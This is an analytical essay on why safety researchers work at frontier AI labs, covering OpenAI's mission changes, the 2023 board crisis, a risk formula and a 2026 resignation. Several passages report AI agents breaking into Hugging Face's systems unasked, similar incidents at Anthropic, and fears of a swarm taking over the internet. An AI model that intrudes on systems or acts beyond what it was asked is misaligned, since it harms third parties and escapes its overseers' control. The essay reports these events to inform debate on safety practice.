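The removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement matters less than it appears to, and is a smaller change than the loss of the promise to stop competing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, drew attention to the removal. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the wording through the company's tax filings and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence that did not mention safety. But that sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which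 dealt with safety in the sentences that followed.

### The departure that led to Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021. Journalists usually say, as Futurism did, that they left over concerns about AI safety and ethics. The people involved have described the split less dramatically.

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had concluded it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue his own with people he trusted. He denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling AI, and pointed out that he had been involved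 in commercialising GPT-3. He said his concern was how to do these things carefully and honestly.

OpenAI's version mentions no conflict, which is normal for a departure announcement. Amodei gave his version four years after the departure, when Anthropic was selling its own models and had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. By then it would have been awkward to say that the founders had left over commerce. The three versions could all be true, since people can leave over safety, research and trust at once. But none of them identifies the specific decision that made the founders leave.

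Interconnects pointed out that Anthropic said many times early on that it didn't want to contribute to an arms race. By the autumn of 2024, many people believed it had the strongest publicly available model. The same essay doubted that repeatedly splitting off is a good way to make AI safer, because each new company takes longer than the last to catch up. This matters particularly to Anthropic's staff because, if leaving was the right response to a company that had strayed from its mission, they may one day have to ask whether they should leave Anthropic.

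### Recruiting and settling arguments

Founding stories help companies hire. In their 2015 announcement, OpenAI's founders hoped that its goal and structure mattered most "to the best in the field". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, twelve people who worked there between 2018 and 2024 described the non-profit structure as a key recruiting tool, especially for candidates worried about safety. Some candidates reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed that non-profit oversight would keep OpenAI honest. These twelve were unusually attached to the mission, and an engineer who joined for the salary would remember recruitment differently. Still, turning down another offer is stronger evidence that a candidate cared about the mission than praising it at an interview.

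By 2025, OpenAI was arguing to a court that turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a social purpose alongside profit, would help it compete for capital and top talent in service of its mission (OpenAI, 2025). Its founders had expected nearly the opposite, that having no financial obligations would attract the best researchers. OpenAI defended both the original structure and the more conventional one by appealing to the same mission.

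People inside a company can also quote a founding text to settle an argument. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. This was hard to reconcile with its 2015 promise to publish, so the company quoted a line from its Charter predicting that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. By relying on the newer Charter, staff could treat secrecy as faithful to the mission, although it would have looked like a breach of the 2015 promise.

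Altman retold the GPT-2 episode in 2026 and drew a different lesson. He called the worry misplaced, but wrote that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". So an early act of caution has become part of the case for releasing systems in steps. Leaders have a large advantage in such arguments because, unlike their staff, they can publish a new version of the story.

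The Charter is also too broad to settle every dispute. Employees can accurately cite its warning about a race without time for precautions to argue for delaying a launch, or its requirement to stay at the cutting edge to argue for going ahead.

### Holding the company to its own story

Staff can use the old version of a founding story against the company. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to consider a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. Most had worked on safety research or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

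Their central argument concerned OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival. Under the plan OpenAI had announced, the new corporation would take over operational control and the non-profit would become a shareholder. According to The Decoder, the brief argued that shareholders who controlled the company would gain by racing to catch up with the rival, possibly cutting corners on safety, so OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to help it. This is a strong argument about incentives, but it also applied with some force to the old structure, because OpenAI already had investors and its employees held equity.

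Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, went further in a declaration filed with the brief. OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company or lose their equity. Altman initially said he hadn't known, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to staff about this and was probably lying about other things, including the Charter. He called the Charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and said it had placed no real check on the company's growth.

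He worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes him more credible. The Charter's text fairly well supports the claim that it was no real check, since nobody had the job of enforcing it. His suggestion that OpenAI had used it as a facade "all along" is much harder to support. A chief executive's dishonesty about exit agreements doesn't show what the people who drafted the Charter in 2018 intended. They may have meant it and later found it too hard to follow. An employee who had relied on it would feel much the same in either case.

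OpenAI replied that its non-profit would stay and its mission would not change. The next month it changed the plan and said that the non-profit would keep control of the new corporation. This met part of the former employees' objection, but state attorneys general had also been pressing the company, and it's unclear how much the brief contributed.

Outside critics used the founders' words in a similar way. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it.

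No court has decided whether the critics are right that OpenAI departed from its founding purpose. The judge in Musk's case against the company rejected the former employees' brief because its factual assertions didn't help her with the legal questions before her, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. The case went to trial in 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

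### November 2023

The OpenAI leadership dispute of November 2023 is the hardest case for any account of founding stories, because nearly everyone involved claimed to be defending the same one. The board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company and had a duty to the mission, not to shareholders. On 17 November it dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned as chief executive in less than a week, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

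The letter's signatories said they couldn't work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". As proof that the board was unfit, they cited the directors' remark to the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But the Charter does allow for this in principle, because if OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping others, the mission could survive the company. The Charter also supported the staff's position, because it calls for OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, and an organisation that had just lost all its researchers could hardly stay there. News reports said that the board had also approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, and that he declined. A merger would have come closer to the Charter's promise of assistance than anything OpenAI has done since.

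It isn't settled that Altman's dismissal was about safety. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, wrote that the directors had doubted Altman would candidly share safety-relevant information, but their original statement didn't mention safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Neither account is conclusive, because Toner was defending her own vote and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

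The staff's motives are at least as hard to judge. An employee devoted to the mission might have signed because the company's collapse would scatter its safety researchers and leave the field to less careful developers. The threat to move everyone to Microsoft only had to frighten the board, so such an employee could have signed even though joining an ordinary profit-seeking company seems a strange way to serve the Charter. Someone with no view about the mission might have signed to keep a team together. Refusing would also have been noticeable, since about nine in ten colleagues signed.

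Loyalty to Altman explains the letter just as well, since the staff asked for his return by name. Financial interest does too, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion, and those shares could have become nearly worthless if it fell apart. Microsoft's offer of jobs also made it less risky to threaten to leave, so signing may not have been much of a sacrifice.

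Each of the four loyalties gave employees a reason to sign, so the number of signatures can't show which one mattered most. A secret ballot would have removed some of the social pressure. It would also help to compare employees with a lot of equity to new arrivals with almost none, or to ask the few dozen who didn't sign why they refused. Even then, many employees could not have said which motive was decisive, because nothing that weekend forced them to choose between the company's survival and their friends, their boss or their savings.

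Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led research on controlling future AI systems, voted as a director to remove Altman. Three days later he said he deeply regretted his part in it and signed the letter, which called for his own resignation from the board. He might have decided that the dismissal was wrong, or that it was right but was about to destroy the company he had spent eight years building.

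Jan Leike, who led the same research with Sutskever, also publicly called on the board to resign. In May 2024 both men left OpenAI, which disbanded their team, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Salib argues that these departures make it harder to see the November crisis as mere corporate politics. They show that serious people at OpenAI were worried about safety within six months of the crisis. But Leike had sided against the board at the time, which makes it hard to divide the company into a safety camp and an Altman camp. He may have changed his mind over the winter, or he may have thought in November that holding the company together was the best way to get the safety work done and stopped believing that by May.

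## The argument for building a technology one considers dangerous

Leike may have stayed at OpenAI through the winter of 2023 because he expected its safety work to go worse without him. Many safety staff reason this way. They believe that their employer's product could cause a catastrophe, and they work on it because they think the danger would be at least as great if they stayed away. Their argument has five premises:

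1. Somebody will build the technology, whatever one company or person does.
2. The danger depends on who builds it.
3. Safety research needs access to the most capable models.
4. Safety staff inside a company can change what it does.
5. These gains outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the field and making it respectable.

A founder can use this argument to justify starting a company, and an employee can use it to justify joining one. The employee's case is easier to make, because someone might think that Anthropic should never have existed but that, since it does, it should have good safety researchers.

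*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the fullest recent statement of the argument. Amodei joined the field in 2014, hoping to speed up medical research, and soon questioned whether he should work on AI at all. He decided that the people building AI could change how dangerous it was, so the risk was not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He concluded that a company that built AI carefully could leave the world safer than if the company didn't exist. OpenAI's leaders had made much the same argument before Anthropic existed, in Altman's 2015 email to Musk and in the OpenAI Charter.

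### Will somebody build it anyway?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November he was putting it more carefully, writing that stopping AI development was infeasible and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, rejects the premise. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop in whatever direction makes money and laws can change what makes money. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised Amodei for stating flatly that others will go ahead regardless. When the head of a leading company says this in public, he can help make it true, because he gives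 his rivals a reason to believe that he will go ahead too.

Amodei can answer that laws are a matter for governments, and that a company that stops by itself loses its place at the front while the others carry on. This is a good answer to anyone who wants Anthropic to shut down tomorrow, but a weaker defence of the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway. That premise can easily turn into the much stronger claim that somebody would build it just as soon without Anthropic, which is hard for a company to defend when it has just released the best model in the world.

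### Does it matter who builds it?

Whether one of today's models will help someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how well the developer tests them. Amodei thinks a careful company can also improve its competitors, through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

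Good habits could plausibly spread this way, though the only evidence for it is Amodei's word. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name the practice to look like a good cultural fit. This seems quite likely, since Anthropic interviews everyone for cultural fit.

The argument is harder to make for more powerful systems. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), a careful company and a careless one might both fail. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with current models, but he thinks Amodei has to assume that competent operations and moderate caution will be enough for later ones. Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to this worry. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging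 Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. The most safety-minded company may therefore have a smaller advantage over its rivals than its founding story suggests.

A defender can reply that a careful company would at least stop if the risks looked serious enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic dropped a more specific pledge of this kind in February 2026, so a sceptic has some reason to want the stopping point in writing, with someone outside the company to judge when it has been reached.

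### Do safety researchers need the strongest models?

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement of its strategy, that some of the most serious problems might only appear in systems close to human ability, in which case researchers would struggle to study them without such systems. Amodei (2026) similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that alignment research on the models of 2023, which couldn't deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

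One problem with this premise is that it always gives a reason to build the next model, since next year's model will always be better to study than this year's. Researchers can also get access without working for a developer. Amodei himself wants outside evaluators to have the same sort of access as employees, and if that works, a safety researcher could examine the strongest models while working elsewhere.

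Still, someone has to build the model that the evaluators examine, and outsiders rarely decide how to train it. The premise therefore supports having safety researchers close to the frontier, but it doesn't show that the world needed another frontier company to employ them. It can even support slowing down. Amodei now calls current models a gold mine of insight. If he is right, researchers could spend a year or two learning from them before anyone trains stronger ones.

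### Can staff change what the company does?

Employees of a frontier developer can have power, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023, but they used it to bring back Altman. It didn't stop the company from disbanding Sutskever and Leike's team six months later.

Safety staff have less influence when they want something that costs money. The company pays them and can move them or shrink their team. Investors and cloud providers put enormous sums into training frontier models and want a return, so even a well-meaning manager can't turn down profitable products for long. Staff also adjust their work without being told to, like the OpenAI researchers who avoided projects they expected the company to block.

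But companies have commercial reasons to use a lot of safety research, because customers want reliable models that follow instructions and don't make things up. The premise is strongest for this kind of work and much weaker for a decision to hold back a finished model. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of the mission. Judging from the record, thezvi thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

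If Ruth, the tester from the earlier example, turned down the job, the company would hire the next applicant. Her contribution is the difference between her work and that person's, which might be large if she is unusually stubborn about odd test results and close to nothing if she isn't.

### Do the gains outweigh the acceleration?

Amodei acknowledges a problem with the last premise. He writes that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards good safety practice, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks that's a bad trade because even Anthropic's best practices fall well short of what superintelligence would need. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can lead by example from second place.

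A safety team also adds legitimacy, which helps a company hire the people who make its models more capable. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports, for example, that Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. His job was pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, so hiring him helped make Anthropic's models more capable. He had been doing the same work at OpenAI, however, so the move may have done very little to speed up the field as a whole.

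To compare the risk removed with the risk added, let R be the risk that the safety work would remove if the company used it, p the chance that the company does use it, and A the risk that the company adds through acceleration and legitimacy. R and A are both in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe.

Net reduction in risk = (R × p) − A

Suppose the safety work could remove 10 points of risk and there is a 40% chance that the company uses it. The expected gain is 4 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

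- If the company adds 1 point of risk, the result is 4 − 1 = 3, and the world is safer with the company in it.
- If the company adds 6 points, the result is 4 − 6 = −2, and the world is more dangerous.

Two people could agree about the value of the research and the company's willingness to use it, and still reach opposite answers because they disagree about acceleration. The amount of acceleration also determines how often the company has to use the research for the work to do more good than harm. The work breaks even when that frequency, p, equals the harm from acceleration, A, divided by the value of the research, R. This is 10% in the low-acceleration case and 60% in the high-acceleration case. With little acceleration, a company could ignore its safety team most of the time and still do some good.

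The size of A depends heavily on the first premise. A is close to zero if rivals would have reached the same point in the same month anyway. But if the company's existence brought that point forward by two years, everyone working on safety, inside and outside the company, lost two years.

The calculation is different for an individual. Ruth adds hardly any acceleration, because testing a model for dangers doesn't make it much more capable. Coxon's work added acceleration directly and removed little risk. So the argument fits safety staff much better than it fits most of their colleagues, although all of them hear it.

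The formula leaves out the benefits of AI, which Amodei weighs heavily, and the question of who has the right to take the risk. Even if the result is positive, a company could be wrong to act on it without asking the people who would bear that risk.

### Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote in a seven-post thread on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the thread at length.

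He gave different explanations for the two companies. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", and argued that anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry ought to be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, but less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

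Anthropic may be right that its rivals are less responsible, and Coxon's charge doesn't show otherwise. But a company that believes this about its rivals has a reason to keep racing no matter what they do, and its progress gives them a reason to hurry. If several companies each think they are the only responsible one, at most one of them is right, but all of them keep going.

His experience of Anthropic was short. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined in July and left before his first shares vested, and *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) puts his time there at about six weeks, or a few months at most. He spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He could easily have learned in that time at Anthropic how people there justify their work, because they talk about it constantly, but he had less chance to see how the company behaves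 when safety and a launch date conflict.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He added that the risk from present models was low and he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

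Many people took Hubinger's post as agreement with Coxon's whole thread. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla* reports that Hubinger was quoting Coxon's post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was confirming what his colleagues fear, and his remark that Anthropic is trying its best is hard to reconcile with the charge that it is irresponsible. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

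Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. That seems a fair description of how Coxon and Hubinger differ. They hold similar views about the danger, but one decided the argument for taking part was no longer good enough.

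When CNN asked Amodei about the resignation that weekend, he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He also said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company when he left, and had been criticising the industry as a whole. Coxon may well have said that to colleagues, but in public he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and named Anthropic.

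### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had published his own essay the day before the interview, arguing that companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

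Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said he did not mean halting training. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he wanted companies to use the extra time for alignment, interpretability, testing and better-run operations.

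In terms of the formula, this is an attempt to reduce A without leaving the race, and it amounts to an admission that A had grown. In Part 2, Amodei also proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, but he wrote that Anthropic's theory of how to do good "remains the same".

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for the proposal, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Governments were much less keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

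These reactions are mixed evidence for the first premise. The two governments that could stop the race showed no wish to, which supports Amodei's view that a halt isn't feasible. But three rival executives said publicly that they were open to going slower, which is some evidence against a company's assumption that nobody else will act responsibly.

Other critics objected to Amodei's part in it. Karpf agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He didn't think the industry should regulate itself. paddo noted that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but proposed setting a pace instead of the possible ban Coxon had suggested. On this reading, the two men disagree mainly about who should be in control.

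Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little unfair, because he mentioned pacing agreements and a ban, though he didn't work out either. Tenbarge and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, reject the premise, shared by Coxon and Amodei, that AI could destroy humanity. Ball calls it a story that the industry has imposed. If he is right, both R and A are close to zero, and safety staff have no dilemma of this kind to resolve. He may be right about the danger, but Hubinger's reply makes it hard to believe that the fear is only marketing, because few companies would choose to advertise that they have no plan.

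### Why people believe the argument

Coxon wrote that outsiders commonly ask why people who truly believe the technology is dangerous are still building it. Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner, two American management scholars, used a version of this question as the title of a 1999 article, *"How Can You Do It?"* They studied how people manage to think well of themselves while doing what sociologists call dirty work, meaning jobs that others regard as physically, socially or morally tainted. They found the answer largely in the work group, whose members share ways of seeing the job that make it honourable, and they described three of these.

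Reframing changes the meaning of the work. A lawyer who defends people accused of murder may say she protects everyone's right to a fair trial. Similarly, a researcher at an AI developer can see the job as making sure someone careful is involved when others build a dangerous technology.

Recalibrating changes the standard by which staff judge their company. Anthropic looks cautious compared with the least careful developer but reckless compared with a world in which nobody trains frontier models, so it matters a lot which comparison its staff make in everyday conversation. A small improvement in safety can also seem enormous to someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake.

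Refocusing moves attention to parts of the job that carry no stigma, such as interesting problems, good colleagues or the diseases that AI might cure. thezvi finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential. But refocusing can be sincere, since Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and it would be odd if Amodei didn't think about that.

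Safety staff fit the theory only loosely, because they are well paid and many people admire them. The stigma comes from part of the public and, probably more painfully, from people in the AI safety movement who think nobody should work at these companies.

The argument could still be correct. A defence lawyer really does protect the right to a fair trial, even though believing this also makes her feel better about her work. But Ashforth and Kreiner's account shows that safety staff would probably find some such argument convincing whether or not it was sound, so the number who accept it is weak evidence that it is right. People who reject the argument mostly don't apply, or they leave, and those who stay own shares that are worth more if the company keeps going. Leaving can be self-flattering too, since it lets people feel they are free of blame.

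Judging whether the argument is sound would require estimating the quantities in the formula. A safety team could begin estimating p by recording every recommendation it makes before a launch and whether the company followed it. Acceleration is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI.

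## How outside reputation shapes the teams

Safety staff have to defend their work to outsiders as well as to themselves. Friends ask why they work for the company, journalists write about it, and rivals may try to recruit them. In 1991, the American management scholars Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich published the classic study of how outside opinions affect an organisation. They studied a transport agency facing a problem that nobody there considered the agency's responsibility.

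### The Port Authority and the homeless

In the 1980s, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey ran airports, a large Manhattan bus terminal and the World Trade Center. Its employees told Dutton and Dukerich that it was a technically expert, ethical, can-do organisation and not a social services agency. When more homeless people began sheltering in the bus terminal in 1982, the agency treated this as a police matter and used an anti-loitering law to remove them. By 1985, homeless people were also sheltering in the airports and the World Trade Center.

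In 1987 the city repealed the law. The Port Authority's police union, which was in a contract dispute, fed the press damaging stories, and people began to complain that the agency was evicting the homeless inhumanely. The agency set up a central team, paid for research and funded two drop-in centres. When the city resisted running the centres, Port Authority staff took on the work, at first with resignation and later with some pride. By 1989 they thought of the agency as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless.

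Dutton and Dukerich explained this by the gap between how the Port Authority's employees saw the agency and how they believed outsiders saw it. Members take outsiders' opinion of their organisation as a judgement of themselves, so a bad image hurts people who think of themselves as ethical professionals. They can close the gap by pressing the organisation to act differently or by changing their idea of what it is, and the Port Authority's staff did both.

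The study covers one agency, and the repeal of the law would have forced a change of policy even if nobody had minded the bad press. But the stories worked even though the union spread them to gain an advantage in a pay dispute, so criticism doesn't have to be fair or disinterested to move people. The agency was also responding to something every commuter could see. Outsiders can see an AI company's launches and resignations but rarely a worrying test result, so this kind of pressure probably does less for the parts of safety work that stay internal.

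### Too little attention to outsiders, or too much

Hatch and Schultz (2002), in *The dynamics of organizational identity*, built the Port Authority findings into a more general model of four processes that influence one another. Suppose newspapers call an AI company reckless. Its staff take in that opinion (mirroring) and compare it with what they have long assumed about themselves, perhaps that they are careful people (reflecting). They write the result into a mission page or a safety report (expressing), which affects what outsiders think of the company (impressing).

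One of the two ways the model can break down is that members listen only to themselves, which Hatch and Schultz call narcissism or self-absorption. Their example is Shell, which planned to dump the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea. Shell's engineers had a risk analysis backed by government data, and the company refused to talk to Greenpeace while pictures of protesters tied to the structure spread worldwide. The engineers may have been right about the risk, but this didn't help Shell with its customers.

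Members may also attend to outsiders so closely that they forget what they stood for, which Hatch and Schultz call hyper-adaptation. They compare it to a politician who follows every poll. They argue that fashion houses such as Gucci chased market share, lost their heritage and later had to recover it.

A safety team could plausibly fail by ignoring outside opinion or by caring too much about it. A self-absorbed team would dismiss its critics as people who don't understand the technology. A team too concerned with its reputation would prefer a striking demonstration of a model misbehaving to a dull month spent checking that a filter works. A team could also do both, because it has several audiences. For example, a researcher might worry a great deal about what LessWrong readers think of a paper and hardly at all about what a senator thinks.

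Hatch and Schultz didn't test their model, and they chose examples whose outcomes they already knew. They also thought both conditions were usually temporary, because outsiders lose interest when an organisation neglects them, and an organisation loses trust if it stands for nothing.

### Who moves where

A developer's reputation affects its managers most directly through hiring. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies are scared their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", because this would make it harder to keep and recruit people. The usual evidence that a reputation for safety helps companies keep and recruit staff is figures on staff moves between companies.

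The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Fortune (2025) repeated the numbers but said the 80% applied to people hired over the last two years. SignalFire had counted people hired at least two years earlier, so Anthropic's figure covers those who joined in roughly the company's first two years.

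SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often forget to update. It also has an interest in the subject, because it invests in AI companies and uses the same data to help companies it has invested in recruit. It credited Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work and a taste for intellectual debate, and didn't mention safety. The retention gap between Anthropic and DeepMind was only two points. SignalFire (2026) gave no retention figures for individual AI developers, so people still cite the 2025 numbers, although Anthropic is now a very different company.

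Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British data-intelligence company that gave its analysis exclusively to Fortune, whose coverage also serves as publicity for Zeki. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In spring 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

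This ratio of hires to departures reflects growth at least as much as loyalty. In an invented example, a company of 100 people loses 10 in a year and hires 220, while a company of 1,000 loses 50 and hires 100. The first has a ratio of 22 to 1 and the second 2 to 1, but people at the first are twice as likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, so one would expect a high ratio even if its staff were no happier than anyone else's.

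Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of generous offers from rivals, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's researchers also suspect that stricter rules on publishing put people off. The complaints about products and publishing are about DeepMind losing its identity as a scientific institute, and none of the reasons has much to do with safety. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which was known for large cash offers.

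None of these figures separates safety staff from other researchers. They show that Anthropic attracts people, but not how much its reputation for safety contributes.

### Why scarce researchers have leverage

Leading AI developers have reason to care what their best researchers read about them in the press, because those researchers are hard to replace. Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report from October, that the companies need highly specialised scientists to improve their models and that very few exist. Competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of these scientists also receive their shares on favourable terms and have considerable freedom to say what they like on X.

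A top researcher who quits takes knowledge to a competitor and gives other people a reason to think about leaving. Executives know this, so a researcher may be able to influence them just by complaining. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people.

Curi's examples come mostly from OpenAI. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. One source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company.

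Researchers have an obvious interest in claiming the credit. OpenAI's spokesperson said the pace of its own technological progress drives its policy, while other sources told Curi that executives were adapting to a public backlash and trying to shape rules they now thought inevitable. These explanations could all be true of the same decision. Researchers' leverage also has limits, as OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information the day before Curi's article appeared.

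People who make models more capable hold most of the leverage, and a safety team can use it only when those people share its concerns. If Ruth, the tester from the earlier example, resigned over a launch, the company would probably fill her post in a few months. Managers would have a much bigger problem if the person leading the next training run shared her worry and said so. This may be a reason for safety staff to spend time persuading colleagues outside their team.

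### Does the reputation match the conduct?

Outsiders would put better pressure on developers if they praised and blamed the right ones. Two sets of scores are meant to help them do this.

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in a study that first appeared in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The risk culture scores look odd beside the companies' reputations. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most developers use, reportedly received 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50% each, and Google DeepMind 10%, with eight of the twelve companies at 10% or below.

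These grades are for documents, so they aren't evidence that xAI's culture is as careful as Anthropic's. A company with good habits that it never describes would score badly. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally publish such results.

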